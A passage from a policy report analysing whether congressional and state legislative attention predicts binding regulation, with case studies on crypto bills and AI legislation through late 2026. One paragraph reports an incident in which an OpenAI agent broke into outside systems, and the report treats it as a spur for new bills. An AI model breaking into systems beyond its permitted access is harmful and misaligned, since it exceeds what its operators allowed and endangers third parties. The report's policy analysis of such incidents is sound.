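The crypto industry's campaign spending did change. Molly White, who writes a newsletter critical of the industry, estimates that it has spent $200 million on elections since 2024. Ferguson and colleagues found that each additional $1,000 a House Democrat received from crypto interests was associated with 0.2 percent higher odds of voting for GENIUS, which compounds to about 22 percent for $100,000. This doesn't show that the money changed anyone's vote, because donors often give to politicians who already agree with them. Democrats who were more conservative or represented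 richer districts were also more likely to vote yes, while the presidential vote in their districts made no difference.

Under President Biden, the SEC took an aggressive approach to crypto companies. Trump came to support crypto during the 2024 campaign and took office with Republican majorities in both chambers. Republicans had controlled the House since January 2023, which was enough to pass FIT21 there but not in the Senate. The changes in control of the Senate and the White House are therefore probably the best explanation for why a law passed in 2025, but they happened almost together, so this one case can't separate their effects.

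It can't be the whole explanation, because the industry's other main bill failed under the same president and the same majorities.

### The CLARITY Act

The CLARITY Act would do roughly what FIT21 tried to do for market structure. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill of the same kind on July 28, 2021 (Troutman Pepper, 2022), so Congress has had such proposals for more than five years.

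The House passed the CLARITY Act in July 2025, with 78 Democrats in favor. After nearly a year of negotiations, the Senate Banking Committee approved it 15 to 9 and called the vote bipartisan. On September 15, 2026, the full Senate voted 49 to 50 against taking it up, and supporters had needed 60 votes (Stablecoin Insider, *Thune Files Cloture on CLARITY Act, Setting Up September 15 Vote*, 2026).

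*The Big Crypto Whiff* (Davis-Diver, 2026) notes that the bill failed despite unmatched industry spending in the midterm elections.

Opposition from banks may explain part of the difference. Ferguson and colleagues write that GENIUS appeared to ban interest on stablecoins, which persuaded banking groups not to fight it hard. The ban soon turned out to have loopholes, and whether companies could pay "rewards" to people who hold stablecoins was still unresolved when the Senate voted on CLARITY. White, writing before the vote, also blamed President Trump's own income from crypto. CLARITY is also a much broader bill, at more than 600 pages, and broad bills give more groups something to oppose, as with general privacy law.

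In mid-November, Daodu (2026), in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, thought the bill was unlikely to pass. It was still waiting in the Senate and will expire on January 3, 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. House Democrats have discussed writing a broader bill of their own.

Regulation may change without a new statute, as it did for biotechnology. Daniel, Sibbitt and colleagues (2026) report in *Cloture Filed on Clarity Act Motion to Proceed* that the CFTC plans to advance crypto rules whether or not the Clarity Act passes.

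### Attention without direction

In late 2022, the attention to crypto looked like a sign of coming restrictions. According to Jenner & Block's *Fintech Focus*, the failures of FTX and other companies overshadowed the broader debate about regulation. On December 14, the Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on why FTX had collapsed and how it had harmed consumers. Jenner & Block report that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill the same day that would have extended anti-money-laundering rules to more of the industry. Bucher thought the scandal might finally have made legislators see that the industry was less serious than it pretended to be.

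The next major crypto law was one the industry wanted. A count of hearings would have recorded the attention but not the change in who was likely to write the law. Bill names could also mislead. Tlaib's STABLE Act of 2020 would have required stablecoin issuers to become banks, but LegisLetter's *Live from the 119th Congress* classes a 2025 bill with the same short name as friendly to the industry. Coding each bill's direction would have distinguished the two.

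Supporters of GENIUS can reasonably call it regulation. It bars companies from issuing payment stablecoins to Americans without approval and regulatory oversight. Issuers must back their coins with safe assets that they can sell quickly, and accounting firms must check those reserves. None of these duties existed in federal law before. Coinbase, a large American crypto exchange, makes a similar case for CLARITY. Its vice chair, Ryan VanGrack, told NPR that people should want crypto regulated whether they love it or hate it (*A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate*, 2026).

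Ferguson and colleagues see both bills as part of a campaign for financial deregulation. They doubt that agencies under budget and political pressure will supervise stablecoin issuers well, and compare the new system to the loosely regulated banks before the Civil War. Despite the apparent ban on interest, one major issuer was already advertising 10 percent returns on stablecoins that customers lent out through affiliated companies. NPR reports a similar objection to CLARITY, which would give most oversight to the CFTC, a far smaller agency than the SEC.

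The GENIUS Act both regulates and promotes the stablecoin industry. It meets the definition of binding regulation because a company that issues stablecoins without approval breaks the law. It promotes the industry by giving stablecoins a legal status they lacked, which is why companies lobbied for it. Its duties count as regulation even if critics are right that they are too weak.

### Scores

| Episode | Evidence of attention | Binding law within 24 months | Score |
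|---|---|---|---|
| First hearings, 2013 | No series | No | Not scored |
| Libra, 2019 | Hearings; 32 bills by April 2020 | Only if the lag starts at the end of 2019 | False alarm, or a hit for crypto in general |
| Hearings and bills, 2021 | Seven hearings in June and July; 35 bills in the year | Tax provision, November 2021 | Hit for crypto, probable miss for tax reporting |
| Hearings and FTX, 2022 | At least 15 hearings; 50 bills by May | No | False alarm |
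| GENIUS, 2025 | No count for 2023 to 2025 | Yes | Not scored |
| CLARITY, 2025–26 | House vote and committee approval, no series | Not yet | Open |

Whether Libra counts as a hit depends on the date from which the lag is measured. The tax provision became law 28 months after the July 2019 hearings but less than 23 months after the end of that year. Calling it a hit is generous, because the provision had nothing to do with Libra.

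Whether the 2022 peak was a false alarm also depends on the window. GENIUS passed about six and a half months after the 24-month window closed, even if the window starts at the end of 2022. A 36-month window would turn the peak into a hit, but a forecaster still could not have told from the count that the industry would support the law. If attention did peak in 2022 and then fall, GENIUS is also a miss under the 24-month rule.

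## AI in Washington: attention and federal action, 2017 to 2026

Unlike cryptocurrency, AI has a yearly measure of attention in Congress, Stanford HAI's count of witnesses at AI hearings. The count rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025. It rose by more than that in a single year, from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023, the first full year after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The record for bills is less complete. The 2024 edition of the AI Index counted 88 AI bills proposed in Congress in 2022 and 181 in 2023, so the number of bills roughly doubled in the year that the number of witnesses rose sevenfold. The 2026 edition counts only laws. Le and colleagues counted both bills and laws, but gave a single total for the six Congresses since 2015.

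Only partial counts exist for 2026. On September 14, Bullis (2026) wrote in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that there were "dozens" of bills to regulate or promote the industry. That looks low compared with 181 in 2023, and probably leaves out bills that mention AI only in passing. Three days later, Saxena counted 11 bills that had cleared committee over the summer. Neither figure can be used to extend the witness series, so it is not yet clear whether attention in 2026 exceeded the 2023 level, although the year's events make that seem likely.

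### Who testifies

The witnesses have changed along with their number. The table gives each group's share of all witnesses at AI hearings.

| Congress | Industry | Government | Academia | Other, including nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | 13% | 35% | 26% | 26% |
| 2019–20 | 19% | 17% | 35% | 30% |
| 2021–22 | 28% | 25% | 19% | 28% |
| 2023–24 | 27% | 15% | 25% | 33% |
| 2025 only | 37% | 10% | 15% | 38% |

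Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group of witnesses, though the mixed "other" category is slightly larger. The early shares are based on very few witnesses. The 2017–18 percentages could reflect, for example, a total of 23 witnesses, three of them from industry. In 2025, about 38 witnesses came from industry and about 10 from government.

Government witnesses mostly explain what their agencies are doing, so their falling share of witnesses suggests that committees have moved from asking how the government uses AI to asking about the companies that make it. That is a step closer to regulation, although companies also testify to prevent or weaken laws.

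The subjects of the hearings are a better guide to regulation than the total number of witnesses. Between 2017 and 2025, 113 witnesses appeared at hearings on AI governance in general and 74 at hearings on national security and defense. The rest spoke about other subjects, including energy and education. Only about a quarter of the witnesses addressed governance, the subject closest to rules for AI companies, so a forecaster who uses the full total is mostly measuring attention to other subjects. The House also heard 36 witnesses on finance and economic policy, while the Senate heard 3. Because a bill must pass both chambers to become law, a surge in only one should count for less.

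### What moves the attention

Attention in Congress adds little to what a forecaster already knows if it only follows the news. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), the political scientist Daniel Schiff tested whether Congress leads or follows the public and the press on AI.

Schiff's data cover January 2017 to December 2019. They include 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI to represent the public, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles containing the words "artificial intelligence" to represent the press. Schiff counted these by week and used keyword lists to mark which messages presented AI as a matter of ethics, economic innovation or competition with other countries. A message could fall into more than one category.

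Two series that both climb will look related even if they aren't. Schiff dealt with this by combining an ordinary regression with an ARIMA model, which uses a series' past values to account for the part of each week's figure that carries over from earlier weeks. The regression then estimates how much one group's output changes in the same week that another group's output rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies.

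| Group whose output rises | Group that responds | Change from its weekly average |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Congress | +22.4% |
| *New York Times* | Congress | +13.1% |
| Congress | *New York Times* | +8.5% |
| Congress | Public | +2.4% |

The public's effect on Congress is the largest, but it amounts to about one and a half extra tweets a week from all of Congress. The percentage may also be too high, because Schiff gives Congress's weekly average as 6.66 tweets, while 1,477 tweets over three years would be more than nine a week. With the higher average, the increase would be about 16 percent.

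A same-week link can't show whose attention changed first, so Schiff also ran a vector autoregression, which predicts each of the three series from the previous two weeks of all three. Public attention explained 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's attention, and Congress had no comparable influence on the public. The effect of the *Times* was smaller and could have been due to chance.

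When the public tweeted about AI and the economy, members of Congress tweeted about 20 percent more on that topic. The estimate for ethics was 13 percent, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the estimate for competition was close to zero. Yet ethics grew from almost none of members' AI tweets in early 2017 to about half by the end of 2019. Something other than the public seems to have caused that rise.

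People who tweet with #AI aren't the general public, and many of them probably work in the field. Schiff notes that earlier research on 100 subjects found no such lead for the general public. The model also leaves out elections and sudden events, which could shift everyone's attention at once. The outcome it measures is tweets, which take even less effort than a bill. Still, the study is a reason to doubt that attention in Congress gives much early warning, because members appear to react within a week or two to public interest, which anyone can observe directly.

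The executive branch also talked about ethics more than it acted on it. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, coded 63 federal strategy documents on AI from 2016 to 2020. Many contained broad statements about ethics, but the specific proposals mostly concerned research funding, access to data, the workforce and defense. Schiff found that ethical problems with a plausible technical fix, such as privacy, fared better than problems like inequality. It may help forecasters to consider whether the speakers at a hearing have a concrete remedy in mind.

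Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings called "Oversight of AI" that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted passages of one to six lines into themes and found three recurring claims: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies building it serve American values. In Leach's view, industry witnesses supplied these ideas and senators adopted them, which made strict regulation look impractical or even unpatriotic.

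Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told senators that the company hoped to help cure cancer but that its current systems couldn't. At a later hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's uses without that caveat. He also doubted that AI development would pause, though some expert witnesses had called for a pause.

Other examples fit less well. Leach quotes both an Nvidia executive and Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, comparing AI to a genie that can't be put back in its bottle, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third. Leach counts ten industry witnesses but gives the total number of participants as 16 in one place and 21 in another. The witness list fits 21, so industry witnesses were just under half of the participants, which is a lot but not the overwhelming majority that Leach describes. The study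 also can't show that the testimony changed minds, because it doesn't measure how often anyone made each claim or what senators believed beforehand.

The study does show that lawmakers can give regulation a lot of attention without passing a statute. One of the six hearings was called "Legislating on Artificial Intelligence" and another "Principles for Regulation". More than two years after the last hearing, Congress has passed no law on the safety of advanced models.

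### The Take It Down Act

The law that followed the 2023 peak, the Take It Down Act, dealt with intimate images, which were not the subject of any of the six hearings. Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced it in June 2024. The Senate passed it without objection that December, but the House didn't vote on it before the Congress ended. The sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025. The Senate passed it in February, the House passed it in April by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on May 19.

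Whether the Take It Down Act makes the 2023 peak a hit depends on whether the 24-month window starts at the beginning or end of that year. Either way, the peak gave little idea of what the law would cover. Someone who followed AI hearings in 2023 would have expected rules for chatbots, licenses for powerful models or perhaps an AI agency. The Act has more in common with FOSTA and COPPA, the laws on sex trafficking and children's data. It targets a narrow practice that hardly anyone wants to defend, and it regulates what people do with images and how platforms respond, but mostly leaves AI model developers alone.

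### From a ten-year ban to no preemption at all

Congress came closer to passing a broad AI law in 2025 than the Take It Down Act suggests, but the broader law would have reduced regulation. In May the House passed a large tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Supporters of preemption then tried and failed to attach it to the annual defense bill.

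President Trump's executive order of December 2025 tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. According to Stanford HAI, it set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the ones it considers too burdensome, and tied some federal funding to states' willingness to avoid conflicting laws. It exempted child safety, data centers and the states' own purchases of AI. An executive order can't displace a state law by itself, so most of the order's effect depends on court rulings or on how much states want the funding.

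Proposals in Congress have narrowed since then. A June 2026 draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years. Roll Call described it as another addition to a growing number of AI frameworks, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By December, according to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three leading bills on advanced AI would override stronger state laws.

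In about a year and a half, the main proposals went from ten years of preemption to none. This was probably the most important change in federal AI policy over this period, and coding the bills by direction would have shown it.

### Bills after the July incident

In July 2026, OpenAI admitted that its agent had broken into outside systems, and within days Senator Mark Warner and Obernolte had each introduced a bill on advanced AI. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer. One would require transparency, incident reporting and outside audits from developers of advanced AI, a description that matches Obernolte's FRONTIER Act. A bill's odds usually rise tenfold once it clears committee.

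By September the pressure had grown. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) reported on September 10 that senators of both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Two days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said the industry had to slow down. Altman agreed the same day, and Elon Musk backed them.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*, describes three senators' AI proposals as of September 15. Senator Josh Hawley had introduced a bipartisan bill on national security, civil liberties and labor. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, wanted to ban superintelligence outright. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to introduce a bill the next day that would require developers to include a way to shut down their systems.

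The Associated Press asked members of both parties that week whether any of it would pass, and they said no. Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed other work Congress hadn't finished, including a budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Warner said that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment".

Warner's remark is a fair summary of punctuated equilibrium. If Congress was still waiting for its moment eight weeks after the July incident, that incident wasn't enough to make it act. In the friction model's terms, the incident raised the signal, but not above the threshold for action.

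For a forecaster in mid-September, the canvass was more useful than the bill count. The number of AI bills was rising, the heads of the largest companies were asking for rules, and eleven bills were out of committee, but the lawmakers who would have to vote said they were too busy. None of the eleven had reached the House floor by September 17.

Even that last fact depends on what counts as an AI bill. On September 16 the House passed a bill that would make state utility regulators consider a standard under which data centers pay the full cost of the new power they need. AI companies are a large part of the reason people worry about these costs, but a keyword search for "artificial intelligence" might miss the bill. It would also be a weak form of regulation if it became law, because regulators would only have to consider the standard.

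### The three frontier proposals

The November election changed which bills mattered. On November 19, the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced the plan for what became the SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). By December 4 there were three serious proposals on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, which Hashim and colleagues compare.

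| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards before internal or external use |
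| Overrides stronger state laws | No | No | No |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, which goes furthest, would also hold developers liable when their models harm other people by acting in unintended ways. It would let the Commerce Department's AI center limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Blumenthal doubted in 2023 that any pause would happen, but a bipartisan draft now includes the legal means to impose one.

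The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three proposals and the only one with a Republican sponsor, but it is a discussion draft, so a tracker that counts only introduced bills would miss it. Obernolte co-led the original FRONTIER Act but isn't formally on the revised version, although Trahan says the two are still talking. Removing preemption may have made the revised bill easier for Democrats to support and harder for Republicans, much as it did with privacy legislation.

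None of the three bills has much chance of passing before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Their sponsors will then have to reintroduce them, with Democrats controlling both chambers and a Republican president still able to veto, so the bills are better read as drafts for 2027. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on the first day of the new session, an 18-month delay would keep most of its measures from starting until the middle of 2028, though the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately.

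Hashim and colleagues argue that the bills are still a very good sign, because members have moved from vague statements to detailed text. That seems right up to a point, since detailed text is harder to produce than a speech and other members can reuse it later, as they did with the early stablecoin bills. But members have been writing detailed privacy bills for more than twenty years, and Congress has not passed a comprehensive privacy law.

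### Chips in the defense bill

In early December, the AI measure closest to becoming law concerned chip sales to China. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the annual defense bill. Negotiators then had to combine the two versions, a stage at which other bills can be added.

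On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, backed a set of chip bills for the first time, which Politico called a significant endorsement (quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, and that leaders of both chambers had already agreed to include three bills in the defense bill. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar Nvidia and other companies from selling China chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Congress hadn't released the final text by December 4, so it could still change or drop the provision, as it dropped the first BIOSECURE Act in 2024.

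Scott's endorsement came the same week that both chambers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that had allegedly reached China. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* describes anger at Nvidia spreading among Republicans, many of whom signaled support for tighter controls. The scandal may well have won the last votes. But the bills existed before the hearings, so a forecaster who read them and followed the defense bill had more warning than one who counted hearings.

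If the ban passes, it will be binding, because a chipmaker that sells to China will be breaking the law. It is less clear whether the ban counts as AI regulation, because it puts a duty on companies that sell the hardware but none on those that build or use AI models in the United States. If a question is only whether Congress will "regulate AI" by the end of 2026, the answer could depend on this one section of the defense act.

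### Action without a new statute

Most federal action on AI since the 2023 peak has not required Congress to act. Stanford HAI's count of AI-related federal regulations, which includes executive orders, rose from 1 in 2016 to 58 in 2025. The Executive Office of the President accounts for 28 of the 58.

Stanford HAI's count of federal AI regulations mixes rules that restrict AI with orders that promote it. Of the seven regulations from 2025 that it describes in detail, five are executive orders on subjects such as AI exports, education and removing barriers to the industry. The other two are agency rules that restrict what companies may do. One limited the transfer of sensitive personal data to certain countries, and the other was the Commerce Department's rule on exports of chips and models, which the government withdrew within months. The total of 58 regulations in a year therefore indicates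 how active the executive branch was on AI, but it is a poor measure of how many duties the branch imposed.

On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) lists six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

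The other was a rule on access to chips. Since November 19, companies have needed a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting time on Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them.

| Action | Date | New statute needed? | Effect on companies |
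|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's Executive Order 14110 | Late 2023 | No | Reporting on advanced models, until Trump revoked it |
| Take It Down Act | May 2025 | Yes | Platforms must remove intimate images |
| Order against state AI laws | December 2025 | No | Aims to remove state duties |
| White House Accord | September 2026 | No | Voluntary audits and safety teams |
| Chip-access rule | November 2026 | No | Licenses for some data centers |

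Attention in Congress may have helped cause some of this. The strongest evidence is the overlap between the FRONTIER Act and the Accord. Obernolte's July bill would have required outside audits, and two months later the companies promised to hire outside auditors. Companies often accept a voluntary rule to avoid a compulsory one, and the White House might have wanted to show that no law was necessary. In the 1970s, revised NIH guidelines and existing agency powers similarly made the recombinant DNA bills seem unnecessary.

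But the threat of a law works only if it is believable, and in mid-September members of both parties were telling reporters that nothing would pass. The companies also had their own reasons. Altman, Amodei and Musk were publicly asking for a slowdown before the Accord, and the July incident had embarrassed OpenAI regardless of what Congress did. Outside audits weren't a new idea either. The incident and the rapid progress of AI could equally well explain the hearings, the bills and the Accord.

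The longer record also suggests that hearings and regulations mostly had a common cause. Both jumped after ChatGPT came out, as one would expect if the technology drove both. If hearings had driven executive action, it is hard to see why that action changed direction in January 2025, when a new president revoked his predecessor's main order within days. Attention in Congress stayed high that year, at 102 witnesses. This was down from 131, but executive activity did not fall with it, as Stanford HAI finds that the pace of regulation held steady.

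Congress had a clearer role in the order against state AI laws, because its failure to legislate left the president a reason to act. Trump signed the order five months after the Senate removed the ten-year ban and shortly after an attempt to put preemption in the defense bill failed. If Congress had passed either version, the order would have had little purpose. A forecaster therefore can't rule out federal action when a bill stalls, since its failure can make an executive order more likely if the president wants what the bill would do.

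Chip controls could be an exception to the common-cause account, because members of both parties had pressed for tighter rules for years. But the November rule took effect before the hearings with Huang, so those hearings can't have caused it. The executive branch acted first, using powers it already had, and Congress was still negotiating its own ban two weeks later.

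## AI in US states and in other countries' parliaments

Congress passes so few AI laws that a single act can determine whether attention there appears to predict regulation. State legislatures together pass more than a hundred a year, enough to calculate a conversion rate, the share of introduced bills that are enacted.

### Bills and laws, 2023 to 2026

The most useful series comes from the government-relations firm MultiState. The bill counts come from its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* and, for 2026, from its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026). The law counts come from its *2025 State of State AI Policy*.

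| Year | Bills introduced | Bills enacted | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Under 200 | Not given | Unknown |
| 2024 | 635 | 99 | 15.6% |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 11.9% |
| 2026 | 1,561 by March | No full count yet | Perhaps 8% |

The share of state AI bills that become law has fallen as the number of bills has grown. Between 2024 and 2025, bills rose by 90 percent but laws by only 45 percent. The 573 additional bills came with 45 additional laws, a ratio of about 8 percent. AI bills still pass far more often in the states than in Congress, where Stanford HAI counts 4 passed out of 221 proposed in 2024, or 1.8 percent. The state passage rate for AI bills is fairly ordinary, since MultiState puts the average for state bills on all subjects at just under 15 percent.

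The figure for 2026 is a rough estimate. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 109 new AI laws by July 1, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. If MultiState's total of enacted laws also falls by 10 percent, the states will enact about 130 of at least 1,561 bills. Bills filed after March would lower the enactment rate further.

The legislative calendar probably explains much of why AI lawmaking appeared to fall in 2026 while attention rose. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. These four states passed about 31 AI laws in 2025, a fifth of the national total, based on the difference between the state totals in Stanford HAI's 2025 and 2026 editions. The other states therefore probably passed more AI laws in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Part of the increase in 2025 also came from these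 four legislatures, which hadn't met in 2024.

Brennen found that 29 states had enacted AI laws by July 2026, down from 39 a year earlier. Brennen suggests that the Trump administration's efforts to block state laws may have had an effect, but up to four of those ten states had no session. Brennen has better evidence that the pressure changed what states worked on, because they moved towards child safety and data centers, which the president's order had exempted. The pressure clearly didn't stop states from introducing bills to regulate AI. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, found that nearly every state with an active session in 2026 did so.

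### Why one tracker's laws don't fit another's bills

In 2024 Stanford HAI counted 131 state AI laws. Dividing that count by MultiState's 635 bills gives a conversion rate of about 21 percent, a third higher than the rate from MultiState's own figures.

The two organizations count different things. Stanford HAI mostly requires the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the final text of a law, while MultiState includes facial recognition and self-driving cars. A bill on self-driving cars that never uses the phrase could be in MultiState's count of bills but not in Stanford HAI's count of laws, and a budget that mentions AI once could be in only the second count. For 2025, dividing Stanford HAI's 150 laws by MultiState's 1,208 bills gives 12.4 percent. This is close to the 11.9 percent from MultiState's figures alone, but only by coincidence, and the same mismatch existed in 2024.

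Other counts for 2025 differ even more. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) found 210 bills that could affect private-sector AI, directly or indirectly. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) cites a National Conference of State Legislatures count of 589 private-sector bills. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) gives roughly 100 laws, while Brennen gives 159. Dividing one source's count of laws by another's count of bills could give a conversion rate anywhere from 8 to 76 percent.

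Enactment rates can be miscalculated even when the counts come from a single tracker. In November 2025, MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) gave the year's rate so far as 10 percent, but 136 laws from 1,136 bills is 12 percent.

### What the laws do

Most state AI laws put no duties on the companies that build AI systems or use them in their business. MultiState sorted the 144 laws of 2025 into four groups:

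- 67 restrict deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video.
- 28 put specific duties on private developers or on businesses that use AI.
- 27 contain no mandates and do things like set up a task force.
- 22 put duties only on government agencies.

Only 28 of 1,208 bills (2.3 percent) became laws that impose duties on AI companies and their business customers. The share rises to about 8 percent if deepfake laws count as binding regulation, which seems right because they forbid people to use AI in certain ways. A forecaster who used the overall rate of 12 percent as the chance that a bill would regulate AI companies would overestimate that chance by a factor of five.

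Laws on the most advanced models are rarer still. California and New York passed them in 2025, and early in 2026 Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found bills on catastrophic risks from such models in six more states. By late October only one of the six, Illinois, had passed its bill into law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Illinois law adds yearly outside audits. The bill also had OpenAI's support, though the company had opposed similar ones, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

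### Do more bills mean more laws?

Jamison and Palacios Figueroa compared states using data from the University of Florida. In the five most common subject areas of 2025, New York considered 76 AI bills and passed relatively few. Texas considered 41 and enacted more than a quarter of them, or at least 11.

Evidence from two other states suggests that the number of bills is a poor guide to regulation. CAID (2026), a tracker of AI bills in Colorado, lists 38 bills with AI as their main subject, of which 13 became law. LexisNexis' *States Continue to Focus on AI Early in 2026* (2026) found 26 AI bills pending in Missouri in January, nearly twice as many as in Florida and four times as many as in New York. Missouri had never passed an AI law, by Stanford HAI's count.

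| State | Bills counted | Became law |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 76 in five subject areas, 2025 | Few |
| Texas | 41 in the same areas, 2025 | At least 11 |
| Colorado | 38 mainly about AI, to early 2026 | 13 |
| Missouri | 26 filed by January 2026 | None by the end of 2025 |

New York had the most bills in this small group and one of the worst records of enacting them. The comparison is crude because three organizations counted three different things. New York's record also looks worse than it is. Its two chambers often introduce matching bills to produce a single law, and MultiState counts both as introduced but only one as enacted. If the Florida researchers also counted both, and every New York bill had a match in the other chamber, the state considered only 38 separate proposals, slightly fewer than Texas.

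Texas legislators also meet in regular session only once every two years, so sponsors whose bills miss a session face a long wait, which may give them more reason to compromise. A proper test would use one tracker's counts of bills and laws for all 50 states over several sessions and include each legislature's total output.

Political scientists have modeled which states adopt AI laws, but using predictors other than legislative attention. In the Niskanen Center podcast *Making AI policy* (2025), Chinnu Parinandi of the University of Colorado describes a study of 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022. States were less likely to adopt AI policy when inflation or unemployment rose. Parinandi attributes this to legislators not wanting the blame for policies that voters might connect with lost jobs. States under unified Democratic control were more likely to adopt AI policy, mainly because Democrats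 more strongly supported consumer protection. Both parties passed laws meant to attract investment. The study found no sign that adoption in one state led others to follow.

Parinandi acknowledges that these findings may already be out of date. The data end at about the time ChatGPT came out, and the pandemic disrupted prices and employment for much of the period. The party gap has since become small. Brennen found that by July 2026, 69 percent of states under full Democratic control and 61 percent of those under full Republican control had enacted AI laws that year. States also copy each other now. In the first half of 2026 they passed 14 laws on companion chatbots, which are designed to act as friends or partners, and most of these laws build on those California and New York passed in 2025.

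Legislative attention to chatbots did produce laws. State legislators introduced more than 100 chatbot bills and had enacted 14 by July, while about a dozen broad bills on businesses' use of AI all failed in 2025. Narrow bills seem more likely to pass, as with internet law.

### After a bill passes

In May 2024 Colorado passed one of the first state laws against algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when software treats people unfairly in decisions such as hiring, housing and medical care. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026).

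Legislators tried to narrow the act in 2025, couldn't agree on how, and postponed it to June 30, 2026. *AI State Legislation* reports that a federal magistrate judge froze enforcement on April 27, 2026, and that the state's attorney general promised not to enforce the act until the legislative session ended. The legislature then repealed the act and replaced it with a much narrower one. AI Law Tracker lists the start date as January 1, 2027. In early December 2026, two and a half years after Polis signed the original act, the main duties had still not taken effect.

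The 24-month rule would count Colorado's act as a success for any peak in attention in 2022 or 2023, because a binding statute followed in time. A count of AI laws would also include the two later laws that delayed and replaced the act. For studying effects on companies, the date a law takes effect is a better outcome measure than the date it is signed.

Legislators weakened the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act before passing it in June 2025. The first version attracted attention as the most comprehensive AI bill in any state, but the final version concentrates on harmful uses, such as encouraging people to hurt themselves. It keeps some transparency duties for businesses and bans unlawful discrimination by AI, though MultiState notes that unequal results alone aren't enough to prove intent.

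Summaries of the Texas act can mislead even careful readers. Stanford HAI's timeline of 2025 describes it as setting "strict rules for high-impact AI", but a later passage in the same chapter explains that legislators had removed most of the private-sector obligations. The act took effect in January 2026. Texas had no regular session that year, so legislators' next scheduled opportunity to change the act is in 2027.

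A veto can mislead in the other direction. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have required safety testing of advanced models. Exactly a year later he signed a milder law, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anyone who had treated the veto as final would have missed one of the most important state AI laws. California's legislature passed another batch of AI bills in 2026. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, reported in mid-September that Newsom had signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits and still had to decide on the rest.

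### From Congress to the states

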